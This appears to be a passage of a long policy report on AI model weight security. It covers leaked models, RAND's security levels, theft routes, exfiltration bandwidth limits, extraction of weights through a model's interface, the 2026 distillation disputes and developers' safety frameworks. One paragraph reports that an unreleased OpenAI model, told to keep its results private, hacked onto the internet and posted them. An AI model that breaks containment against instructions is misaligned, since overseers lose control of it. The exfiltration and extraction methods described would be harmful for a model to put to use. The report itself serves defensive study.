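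| SDXL 0.9, early July 2023 | SDXL 1.0, 26 July 2023 | About 3 weeks | More open: weights for anyone, with commercial use | Had planned the open release before the leak |
| miqu-1-70b, late January 2024 | Mistral Large, 26 February 2024 | About 4 weeks | Hosted access for the public; weights private | Called the leaked model old and asked for credit |
| Llama 3.1 405B, 22 July 2024 | The same model's official release, 23 July 2024 | 1 day | None: open-weight release as planned | Published a general defence of openness |

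### Three hypotheses about the effect of a leak

If a leak makes a developer more cautious, its next release should take longer than the last one or reach fewer people, and the developer should spend the extra time on security. Only NovelAI's interval is long enough to fit, and nothing the company has published links it to the theft. Mistral kept tighter control over the weights of Mistral Large, but it released the model quickly and was continuing an existing practice. Meta attributed its delay of the 34-billion-parameter Llama 2 to safety testing.

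A leak might instead speed up release, because there is no point in withholding what people already have. Llama 2 and SDXL 1.0 both came soon after a leak, and both were more open than the model that leaked. But Llama 2 was a new set of weights. Nobody outside Meta had a right to them or, as far as the public record shows, a copy, so Meta could have kept them private. The argument applies only to the leaked weights, and Meta never published the original LLaMA under a broad licence. The argument is stronger for SDXL 1.0, which was closer to its leaked predecessor, but Stability had already promised to publish SDXL 1.0.

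A leak could still encourage openness indirectly, by showing the developer what happens when outsiders get the weights. Meta had watched hobbyists improve LLaMA, and Zuckerberg's comments in June 2023 suggest that he saw this as a gain. This is the most plausible way that any leak influenced a later release. It would have affected Llama 2's licence more than its release date, because the model was already in training.

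If leaks had no effect, developers should have carried out the plans they already had. That fits SDXL 1.0 and Llama 3.1 405B very well, Mistral fairly well, and NovelAI as far as outsiders can tell. It does not quite fit Meta in 2023, which said in March that it would keep its restricted system but abandoned it in July. Of the three hypotheses, "no effect" fits the most cases, though the LLaMA leak may have led Meta to be more open.

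This is weak evidence. It comes from five leaks at four companies, with Meta accounting for two of the leaks. Release plans also made some of the companies vulnerable, since Meta, Stability and Mistral lost weights that they had sent to outsiders or were about to publish. Companies that like to share are more likely to suffer a leak and more likely to go on sharing afterwards, so their openness after a leak may just continue an earlier habit. There is no matched group of developers without leaks, and the whole industry sped up in 2023. The leaked models were also mostly modest, and a company that lost its best closed model to a rival might react quite differently from one that lost a research model a few months before replacing it.

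Developers discussed these decisions in private, and a company has little reason to say publicly that a leak frightened it. A frank answer to the senators' question about Meta's plans would be better evidence than all the intervals in the table.

### Why developers were already becoming more secretive

The leading developers began to withhold weights well before any of these leaks. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages during 2019, citing misuse, and offered GPT-3 only through a hosted service in 2020. Google published the weights of T5 in 2019 and Switch Transformer in 2021, but kept those of LaMDA and PaLM private in 2022. Meta's OPT-175B, in May 2022, was apparently the first model comparable to GPT-3 whose developer shared the weights with outsiders. Meta presented OPT as a response to restricted access, which it argued was keeping researchers from understanding the models' faults.

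OpenAI was even more secretive about GPT-4, omitting the model's size, architecture, training data and hardware from the technical report it released on 14 March 2023. The LLaMA torrent had appeared eleven days earlier, but OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 the previous August and had kept its weights private since GPT-3. No earlier leak of OpenAI's own weights is known. OpenAI cited the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large models as its reasons for withholding details about the model. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason for the time being, though he expected safety to matter more later. He also said that OpenAI's earlier openness had been a mistake. Four months later, Confino's headline contrasted his phrase "just not wise" with Meta's decision to publish Llama 2.

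Fear of theft could have contributed to OpenAI's decision to withhold details, even without a leak. A secret architecture makes stolen weights somewhat harder to use, and a company worried about spies might not say so. But OpenAI didn't cite theft, and competition is enough to explain the decision, because the details would have helped rivals build their own models.

Companies protect intellectual property such as methods and weights largely to stay ahead of competitors. Zuckerberg wrote in Meta's August 2026 essay that even a two-month advantage is "incredibly valuable". A company's choice of what to release often reflects where it expects to make money. Nvidia published the code for its Megatron language model but not the trained weights. The code encourages other people to train models on Nvidia's chips, whereas free weights might have made that training unnecessary.

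Copyright gives developers a different reason for secrecy, which applies more to training data than to weights. Meta's paper on LLaMA listed the model's training datasets, including a collection of books. In early July 2023, authors sued Meta over those books and cited the list in their complaint. The paper on Llama 2, which came out less than two weeks later, said only that the data came from publicly available sources. Meta may already have decided, before the lawsuit, to disclose less, since legal trouble over training data was already likely. It released Llama 2's weights more openly than LLaMA's but disclosed less about how it had made the model.

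Regulation visibly affected releases in 2024. Meta said in July that it would not release its coming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the European Union, and blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment. When it published the Llama 3.2 vision models that September, the licence excluded individuals and companies based in the EU, while developers elsewhere could download the weights. Fear of leaks cannot explain this difference, because people in Europe could easily get copies of weights published in the United States.

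The concern about misuse was sincere at least in part. Iulia Turc, a former software engineer at Google Research, said that ethical worries were the most important reason for holding LaMDA back and that Google hesitated to use generative models even in its own internal products. Keeping the models out of those products earned Google nothing, so the ethical explanation is harder to dismiss as a cover for commercial motives. But in March 2023, when ChatGPT already had a huge audience, Google opened Bard, a chatbot built on LaMDA, to the public. Google had decided it could accept the risks of letting people use the model, but it still did not release the weights.

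## How can a frontier model be stolen or copied, and what does protection cost?

A company that keeps its weights private has to guard them for as long as they are worth stealing. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) introduced the SL1 to SL5 scale and described who might try to steal weights, how they might do it, and what security would stop each kind of attacker. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 staff of frontier AI companies and six national security officials. Even a perfect defence of the weights would not stop distillation, which requires only the model's answers.

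### Attackers and their routes

RAND sorted attacks into five classes, OC1 to OC5, by "operational capacity", which combines the skill, money and prior access behind an operation. OC1 covers amateurs, and OC2 covers professionals who take easy opportunities. OC3 includes famous criminal groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees. States carry out most OC4 and OC5 operations, and the same agency can carry out both kinds. A leading agency can mount a hundred or more OC4 operations a year. OC5 is for the handful of operations that the most capable states give top priority.

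RAND grouped disgruntled employees with crime syndicates because defending against either takes a similar investment, although the measures only partly overlap.

The study groups 38 ways to steal model weights into nine categories. Attackers can exploit software flaws, steal or guess a login, break the system that checks logins, or bypass it by finding a forgotten copy with weaker protection. They can eavesdrop on networks and equipment, enter a building, or compromise a supplier. They can also bribe or blackmail employees, or get their own agent hired. The ninth category is specific to AI and includes attacks on machine-learning software and attempts to reconstruct a model from its answers.

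Many of these routes are familiar from ordinary computer crime. One of RAND's examples is the breach of LastPass, a password manager. Attackers got in through a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer, which the vendor had fixed more than two years earlier. The routes are largely independent, so a company can't make up for careless hiring with excellent software. And if one copy of the weights is badly protected, thieves can take that copy however well the company protects the others.

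RAND asked its experts to score, from 1 to 5, how likely a single operation in each class was to succeed by each route. The scores assume an average technology company with only SL1 protection, so they don't give the odds of success against a frontier developer. They are mainly useful for comparing the classes. Eight of the 38 routes were probably out of reach for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5, and a company that plans only for criminals may have overlooked them.

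The experts largely agreed about the weaker attackers and the seriousness of the insider threat. They disagreed about states, and mostly agreed that the risk from AI-specific routes was unknown. RAND warned that the scores might be too low, since most advanced intruders go undiscovered for years. A state that has already built its tools also spends little to use them on another target.

### The five security levels

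Each security level corresponds to one class of attack, and each includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | What it should usually stop | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks (OC1) | Commercial security products; multifactor login; access logs; encryption where practical |
| SL2 | Most professional opportunists (OC2) | Weights on servers only, never on staff devices; monitoring of copies; outside security reviews |
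| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Far fewer people with access; software interfaces that resist copying; approval by several people; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies (OC4) | Isolated storage; limits on outgoing data built into hardware; confidential computing; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | A completely isolated network; extremely reliable suppliers or in-house products; protection equivalent to that for Top Secret material; eight independent layers |

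SL2 does not cover insiders, whom RAND considered one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. At SL4 the developer builds the most critical protections into hardware instead of trusting software, and may have to rearrange the data centre to do so. SL5 was "currently not possible" in 2024, and RAND thought reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

The two lowest security levels are well supported, because the experts agreed on what belonged in them. They disagreed widely about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would keep out every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. A claim to have reached SL4 or SL5 is therefore better evidence of which measures a developer has installed than of which attackers could still get in.

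Outsiders have only rough estimates of developers' security levels. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk published by the research group FAR.AI, guessed that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and getting solidly to SL3, and perhaps a few very advanced ones had started on parts of SL4. The speaker noted that no company states this publicly. The Financial Times report that placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 broadly fits that guess, but it also lacks public confirmation. If both are right, the leading companies' defences are suited to stopping criminals and disloyal staff, but a state agency could probably breach them with a routine operation.

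Some groups are trying to make the highest security level attainable. According to *Securing AI from exfiltration*, the SL5 Task Force is developing prototypes and a standard that AI companies could adopt, and the Intelligence Security Lab is working on highly secure clusters.

### What each stage of use adds to the exposure

RAND distinguished five settings in which a developer has to protect a model: training, research on the trained model, internal deployment, hosted service, and installation at another organisation's site.

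During training, the weights are spread over a large cluster of chips. Developers save copies at intervals so that they don't lose weeks of work to a hardware failure, and a copy from late in the run may be almost as valuable as the finished model. The engineers who keep the cluster running need some access to the machines that hold these copies.

Research involves more people, and they want freer access because they use their own code to change the weights. It also creates more versions of the model. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes "helpful-only" variants, which researchers use in tests and which lack the public model's refusals. Someone who stole one of these would not need to remove its safeguards.

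Deploying a model internally adds the rest of the staff, and increasingly the model itself, to the possible routes by which its weights could leak. Transformer reports that Claude writes over 80% of Anthropic's internal code, and that OpenAI increased the share of computing power it used for writing internal AI code a hundredfold in six months. An AI agent that writes and runs code may have permissions much like an employee's. The article raises the possibility that a malicious insider could get a well-behaved model to hand over its own weights. It also describes an unreleased OpenAI model that was told to keep its benchmark results private but hacked its way onto the internet and posted them on GitHub. The model got data past a barrier that should have stopped it, although a file of results is tiny compared with a set of weights.

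A hosted service needs an internet connection and enough copies of the model to answer everyone quickly. Developers often run some of these copies in the data centres of partner cloud companies, whose technicians, guards and suppliers they did not choose. Suppose each site had a 2% chance per year of losing the weights. With ten independent sites, the yearly risk would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. The 2% is invented, and real sites are not independent, since a flaw in shared software could expose all of them together. But more sites still mean more risk, which is why RAND wanted developers to centralise copies on a small number of systems as early as SL2.

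Foreign data centres also carry a risk from the host government. In its scores, RAND mostly assumes that a foreign state has to work in secret, and it warned that organisations would find protection much harder in countries whose intelligence services use state power on their own soil. The same reasoning applies to a copy that an American company keeps abroad, because the local authorities may be able to enter the data centre with or without a warrant.

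A developer has the least control over a model when a customer runs it on its own machines. Encryption and tamper-resistant hardware can help, but the customer controls the building and has as much time as it likes to get around them. The leak of Mistral's miqu model is a mild example of the danger, since the leaker worked for a customer with early access.

### What the main defences cost

Isolation is the most disruptive defence. A cluster with no outside connection is hard to attack remotely, but staff can't download a software library, bring in new data or send out results without a special procedure. Under RAND's SL5 benchmark, engineers could not plug an outside device into the isolated network, even to fix a critical fault in the running service. RAND proposed complete isolation for weights except in production use, because a model that serves customers has to exchange data with them.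 It called for further research on how to run such a service at SL5.

Limiting the number of people with access affects research more directly. Some of RAND's experts insisted that a developer had to cut this number to the low tens to secure its weights. Others called such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. RAND's compromise was to let more people use the weights through software that returns the results of an experiment but makes the file hard to copy. This keeps much of the convenience of direct access, but researchers who want to run an experiment the software doesn't support have to wait until somebody extends it.

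Two-person approval prevents any employee from carrying out a sensitive operation alone, which also hinders an intruder who has stolen one employee's login. Waiting for approval hardly affects a team that moves weights between clusters once a week, but it greatly slows someone who changes an experiment every hour. Colleagues who receive constant requests may also start approving them without checking.

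Ordinary encryption costs little, but it protects weights only in storage and in transit, because the chips have to decrypt them to calculate. *Confidential computing* reduces this exposure by decrypting data only inside a protected part of the hardware, which the machine's administrators can't read. The hardware can also prove which software it is running before the developer sends it the key. This would be especially useful in a partner's data centre, because the developer would need to trust the partner's staff much less. RAND's experts overwhelmingly favoured confidential computing as the next strategic step, though in mid-2024 it was not ready for production. It can slow the model somewhat, and it makes faults harder to diagnose because the developer's own engineers can't read the protected data either.

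The experts who advised RAND disagreed most about measures that would greatly reduce productivity and collaboration. *Securing AI from exfiltration* describes how developers have compromised so far, with security teams wanting stronger protection but trying not to slow development. RAND's SL4 benchmark instead puts preventing leaks above the organisation's other goals. Some of the work for SL5, the highest level, could take years, so a company that discovers a weakness just before a launch can't reach that level in time by spending more.

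### How long would the weights take to leave?

An intruder who reaches the weights still has to get them out, and a limit on outgoing data can make this very slow. The calculation is simple:

transfer time in seconds = file size in bytes × 8 ÷ connection speed in bits per second

A model with 1.05 trillion parameters, stored at 1 byte each, takes up 1.05 TB, or 8.4 trillion bits. At 1 gigabit per second, a thief could copy it in about 2.3 hours. At 1 megabit per second, copying it would take about 97 days, and the thief would have to go unnoticed the whole time.

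RAND's experts argued heatedly over such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and severely harmful to legitimate use. How much a limit interferes with normal work depends on what the connection carries. A connection of 1 megabit per second carries 125,000 bytes per second. At about four bytes per token, that is some 31,000 tokens per second, enough to write answers for roughly 600 customers at once if each receives 50 tokens per second. A text service could operate with this limit on each small group of servers, but a video service could not, and neither could a researcher who needs to move large files of experimental data.

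The total allowance across all the servers also matters. If a developer had 100 such groups, each with its own 1-megabit allowance, an intruder taking a different part of the file from each one could copy the whole file in slightly less than a day.

A thief could need less than 97 days. Compressing the weights to 4 bits each would halve the time to about 49 days. A person who carries the file out on a portable drive avoids the network limit, which is why RAND's SL4 measures prohibit devices near the machines that store the weights. An intruder who controls the software that sets the limit can raise it, so RAND wanted the limit built into hardware. Theft over the network could also take longer than 97 days, because legitimate traffic uses part of the allowance and a thief who wants to stay hidden can't use all the rest.

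A thief might disguise pieces of the weights as ordinary answers to customers. The developer can check for this by rerunning a sample of requests on a separate, trusted machine and comparing the results. Given the same weights, request and random choices, a model should produce nearly the same answer, so a large discrepancy suggests that someone has tampered with the output. The check uses extra computing power, and it can't be perfect, because different chips round numbers slightly differently. Still, if it left the thief only one byte in every hundred for hiding data, the 97-day theft would take almost 27 years.

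### What outsiders can recover through the interface

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini et al., 2024) showed that part of the weights of some hosted models could be recovered from their answers. The attack used interface features that revealed information about the scores behind each choice of token.

At each step, a language model multiplies a list of internal numbers by a final matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary:

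scores = W × x

Here x is a list of h internal numbers, and W is a matrix with V rows and h columns, where V is the size of the vocabulary. V may be 50,000 or more, but h is usually only a few thousand. The lists of scores can therefore differ in only h independent ways, however varied the requests. Anyone who collects more than h lists can count these ways to find h, the model's internal width, and can then work out W, apart from an unknown change of coordinates.

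Carlini and colleagues spent less than $20 to recover the final matrices of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, which showed that the models' internal widths were 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the width of the larger GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering its whole final matrix would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after the researchers warned them.

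This attack extracted real weights, but very few of them. In a model with GPT-3's published dimensions, the final matrix would contain 50,257 × 12,288 numbers, or about 618 million of the model's 175 billion weights (0.35%). The attack works because that matrix produces the scores directly, which the earlier layers don't. No one is publicly known to have recovered a complete frontier model through its interface.

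Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, doesn't require this mathematics. Stanford trained Alpaca on 52,000 answers from an OpenAI model. In 2026, American companies and officials accused Chinese developers of doing the same with many millions of answers.

### The distillation disputes of 2026

On 23 February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of "industrial-scale campaigns" to extract Claude's abilities, Fortune (2026) reported. According to Just Security, the campaigns used fraudulent accounts and infrastructure for evading detection, and deliberately circumvented Anthropic's defences. The alleged targets included coding, the use of software tools and the step-by-step reasoning that precedes Claude's answers, according to Tom's Hardware. OpenAI sent a House committee a memo on the subject the same month, according to Mahmood's written testimony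 to that committee.

In April, White House science and technology director Michael Kratsios took up the accusation in a memo, saying that these campaigns let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). China's embassy called the claim "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member who studies US-China competition, told the Senate that there was strong evidence of Chinese companies distilling American models.

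In September, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA published a joint advisory on the campaigns. The advisory described systems for spreading millions of requests across different accounts and platforms, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the advisory named six companies and listed the American models each had allegedly targeted since late 2024.

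Anthropic published new figures that month. *偷把用户请求转接Claude？* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界, reports Anthropic's counts for Moonshot and DeepSeek, and the US radio station WDEZ reports the much larger count for Alibaba. All the numbers in the table come from Anthropic.

| Accused company | Period | Exchanges with Claude | Accounts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Disclosed in February 2026 | More than 150,000 | Not given separately | Tom's Hardware |
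| Moonshot | Disclosed in February 2026 | More than 3.4 million | Hundreds | Tom's Hardware |
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax together | Disclosed in February 2026 | More than 16 million | About 24,000 | Fortune |
| Moonshot | May–July 2026 | More than 23 million | 5,380 | 金融界 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | More than 12.1 million | Not given | 金融界 |
| Alibaba | May–July 2026 | More than 151 million | More than 3,500 at the daily peak | WDEZ |

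RAND's SL3 measures include a limit on the number of requests per login, but such a limit may achieve little. If all of Moonshot's 23 million exchanges went through the 5,380 accounts, each account averaged about 46 a day, which a busy programmer could easily reach. Alibaba's alleged traffic was easier to spot because it peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or up to about 860 per account.

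Anthropic also described a newer method, saying that Moonshot had forwarded its own customers' questions to Claude and passed off the answers as Kimi's, according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*. In one instance, Anthropic counted nearly 300,000 such requests, mostly to its Opus model. One Kimi user had uploaded footage from hundreds of Chinese surveillance cameras, some of them outside military facilities, and so unknowingly shared it with an American company. This traffic is hard to tell from normal use because the questions come from real users.

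NDTV Profit reported that Moonshot declined to comment on the September report and that DeepSeek and Xiaomi, which Anthropic accused of similar practices, did not respond to a request for comment outside business hours. China's Commerce Ministry had recently said that the accusations of industrial-scale distillation had "no factual or legal basis" and had threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese AI companies.

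Anthropic can count requests and notice accounts that behave alike, but it can't see what happened to the answers. NDTV Profit reports only that Anthropic believes Moonshot trained on them. A company short of computing power might instead have forwarded its customers' questions to Anthropic to get them answered. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses and was preparing to sell shares to the public. The agreement of three US agencies makes it more likely that large-scale distillation took place, but doesn't show how much the distillers gained.

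### How much of Kimi K3 came from Claude?

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. According to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*, the model had 2.8 trillion parameters and beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on several benchmarks, though it trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Citing information held by the US government, Kratsios said that Moonshot had distilled Fable in developing Kimi K3, using an internal platform that switched between several means of access to avoid detection.

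The public evidence was weaker. A circulating screenshot showed K3 calling itself Claude, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research, found that it did so in a significant share of its answers. This fits the accusation, but a model could also learn to do this from the many Claude conversations that people have posted online. The behavior is better evidence that the training data included Claude's text than of how the text got there or what K3 learned from it. Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers objected to the lack of evidence and that some pointed to K3's technical innovations.

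Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Kratsios both described the distillation as "stealing", according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, called it "IP theft and industrial espionage" in a post quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026). But nobody in this dispute has shown that Moonshot took any weights. Moonshot still had to train 2.8 trillion parameters, which requires a great deal of computing power however good the examples are. Kratsios also accused Moonshot of acquiring restricted Nvidia chips and using others in Thailand, which suggests that the company still had to pay for a large training run.

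How much distillation contributed to K3 is unknown, as Transformer acknowledged. Finding out would require training the model with and without Claude's answers and comparing the results. Only Moonshot has the data to do this, and it has no reason to spend the money. Benchmark scores can't show this because they measure what K3 can do, not where it learned to do it.

Moonshot promised to publish K3's weights on 27 July. If K3 did gain any abilities from Claude, anyone could then download them with the weights, and Anthropic could not recall them, just as Meta could not recall LLaMA.

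### Why distillation is hard to stop

Distillation is harder to screen for than most misuse because the individual requests are often harmless. A request to fix a program looks the same whether the answer goes to a programmer or into a training set. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic reported that all the misuse it described between December 2025 and August 2026 involved Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, except for one case of distillation that involved its more advanced Fable or Mythos-class models.

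Developers can demand proof of identity, allow each customer fewer requests, hide more of the model's reasoning or reserve their best models for customers they know. These measures all inconvenience honest customers, and determined distillers can get around some of them. Anthropic already barred access from China, but most of the accounts it linked to Moonshot appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Stronger protection for the weights, even in an SL5 data centre, would not have stopped any of the 151 million requests that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba, because they arrived through the same interface as everyone else's.

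## What must be secured before a model is trained, used or released?

Developers mostly decide for themselves how well to protect their weights and when that protection must be ready. The largest have published frameworks that require stronger security for models with particular abilities, and laws in the European Union and California now require documents of this kind. The frameworks are fairly precise about the abilities but much vaguer about what a company must do if its security isn't ready.

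### Anthropic's original pledge

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, in September 2023. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the research centre GovAI, the company committed in the first version to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It called the sets of protections AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which are a different scale from RAND's SL1 to SL5.

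From October 2024, Anthropic's policy set separate standards for security and deployment. The ASL-3 Security Standard was meant to keep attackers from stealing the weights, and the ASL-3 Deployment Standard to keep customers from misusing the hosted model. A model that could help people who had basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons needed both. A model that could fully automate the work of a junior AI researcher needed the security standard even if Anthropic never released it.

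In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic still described the policy as a public commitment not to "train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safety and security measures. If a model needed ASL-3 protections that weren't ready, Anthropic had to use interim measures that reduced the risk to an acceptable level. If it couldn't reduce the risk enough, it had to withdraw the model from customers or, where the weakness was in security, delete the weights. It also had to stop training any model of similar ability until the security standard was in place. Few companies have promised such drastic steps, but deletion follows from METR's argument that cancelling a launch doesn't protect weights already stored on a poorly defended server.

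Anthropic (2026) still publishes the list of security controls it planned for ASL-3 in 2024. Employees would lose permanent access to the weights. To get temporary access, they would have to give a reason, get a colleague's approval and confirm the request with a hardware device. Researchers would work through tools that didn't expose the weights directly. Anthropic also planned to use fake weight files as bait for intruders and to sweep its offices for listening devices.

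### ASL-3 in practice

Anthropic activated both ASL-3 standards as a precaution on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. According to its report *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic had ruled out that earlier models crossed the weapons threshold. It could not do so for Opus 4, although it had not established that the model crossed it. The company's previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had not required the standards, but Anthropic had started work on them early because it expected a later model to need them.

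Anthropic's new ASL-3 defences included a limit on how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. Anthropic did not publish the limit, so outsiders can't work out how long a theft of Claude would take. In August 2026, ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reported that the company was blocking outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default and reducing how many human and automated accounts could reach the weights. Apparently some clusters could still send data out by default more than a year after ASL-3 began.

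The security standard covered criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, ordinary employees and state hackers who attack many targets indiscriminately. It did not cover a state operation aimed specifically at Anthropic, or the few private groups with similar resources. On 14 May 2025, eight days before the launch, Anthropic also excluded "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who had, or could request, lasting access to the systems that process the weights. Until then, the only insiders it had explicitly excluded were highly sophisticated ones working for a state.

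### Were the insiders a reasonable exclusion?

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research objected that Anthropic had quietly weakened its security requirement just before it had to meet it. He pointed out that many of the company's technical staff might count as sophisticated insiders under the new definition. The change also made ASL-3 differ from RAND's SL3, which is supposed to stop insiders as well as criminal syndicates.

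Anthropic gave its reasons in the policy's change log, reprinted in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The weapons threshold concerned large numbers of people getting access to a model without safeguards. Anthropic thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a way of wording requests that reliably defeats a hosted model's safeguards, than through theft. It added that few employees could steal the weights, so these employees added little to the overall risk. For automated research, the main danger was that a model would sabotage work inside the company, which doesn't require theft.

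This reply works better for theft than for leaks, because an employee who posts the weights online makes them available to many people, while one who sells them to a single buyer does not. LLaMA and miqu were both leaked by people with legitimate access. Hardware costs would have kept some amateurs from running a leaked Opus 4. The number of insiders also matters less if one is enough to leak the weights.

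Anthropic's reasons would have applied equally well in October 2024, when it wrote the standard, but it adopted them only when the standard was about to take effect. That timing doesn't prove the reasons were wrong. Later in 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued that Anthropic was probably not meeting even the narrower standard. He reasoned that it had promised to resist corporate spies, yet kept weights in data centres owned by large technology companies, some of which were its competitors.

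### The rewrite of February 2026

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold for automating junior research work. It admitted that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. On 24 February, it replaced the whole policy with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which no longer included the general pledge to pause.

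Anthropic mainly argued that a pause by one company could make the world less safe. If it stopped to improve its protections while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on leading models. The company acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, said in Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* that Anthropic had hoped its unilateral commitments might lead to a treaty or legislation, but neither had materialised.

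Holden Karnofsky, who helped originate the policy, gave a reason closer to the difficulty with Opus 4.6. He wrote that the old commitments pressured staff to play down a model's abilities in internal assessments, with little benefit to safety. Assessors have an incentive to understate a model's dangers if admitting them obliges the company to stop work. Karnofsky also thought that unreachable goals motivated people poorly, much as a runner does better by aiming for a personal record than a world record.

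Weight security may have been an unreachable goal for Anthropic. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an unofficial summary of the announcement, the company doubted that it could meet the higher ASLs alone and cited RAND's judgement that robust protection against state attackers was "currently not possible". The old policy would still have required that protection for a sufficiently capable model, so Anthropic would have had to stop for as long as the engineering took, perhaps years.

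Shakeel Hashim, writing in Transformer, accepted that the argument made sense on its own terms, but he found the change troubling because it abandoned the principle that a company should not build what it can't confidently make safe. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot" commit to certain practices unilaterally, but Hashim thought "will not" would be more accurate. A defender of the change, in a personal post also called *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replied in effect that the old pledge had never been as firm as people believed. Anthropic had always been able to revise it and had warned that it might if competitors didn't make similar commitments.

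Both points are fair, and together they suggest that the pledge was weakest where keeping it would have hurt the company most. A company can keep a promise to finish some security work before a launch, but it is much less likely to stop for years while its rivals continue, particularly if it can rewrite the promise first.

### What Anthropic promises now

The current version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. It separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and the two differ most on security.

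Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections for models that can help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. For these models, it recommends that all developers meet the modest standard of guarding against "opportunistic theft". For models that could replace the rare experts needed to design new weapons, it recommends security roughly in line with RAND's SL4, which is meant to defend against state agencies. But for its own models of this kind, Anthropic promises only protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more uses.

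The threshold for automated research is higher than it was under the old policy. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI plausibly causes two years' progress to happen in one. In Anthropic's example, if effective computing power normally grew ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year to meet the second condition.

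For models past this threshold, Anthropic again recommends about SL4, this time with protection against any malicious employee, including the chief executive. Companies that follow the same safety rules would not have to treat one another as threats. Anthropic itself plans to complete "moonshot" security research projects and to log all critical development work, using AI to look for suspicious behaviour by staff or models. These measures may be useful, but neither commits Anthropic to reaching SL4 by any date.

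Anthropic now commits to delay in two situations, both of which require a "highly capable" model, meaning one past the automated-research threshold:

- Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. It will then delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
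- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind. It will then delay until its own protections are at least as good.

A model that could help a well-funded team design a new biological weapon, but couldn't automate AI research, would therefore not trigger any of the promised delays, even if its weights were badly protected. In July 2026 Anthropic also clarified that it would not treat the research threshold as crossed if AI only offset a slowdown from other causes. This means the promised delays would begin later than under a looser reading of the threshold, if they begin at all.

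Anthropic can pause whenever it likes, and its policy has stated this explicitly since April. Otherwise it relies largely on public disclosure. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. The chief executive and the official responsible for the policy decide whether the protections are adequate. The board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve if the case depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models are just as dangerous. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August also covers a review that models undergo before internal deployment, but the policy does not require a particular level of weight security before that deployment.

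### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, last fully revised in April 2025, tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI's ability to improve itself. It has two levels of concern, High and Critical. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines a High capability as one that could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm" and a Critical capability as one that could "introduce unprecedented new pathways".

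| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helps people with basic training create known threats | Helps experts create highly dangerous new threats, or completes the work without people |
| Cyberattacks | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws | Finds unknown flaws and exploits them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance |
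| Self-improvement | Helps each researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would | Fully automates AI research |

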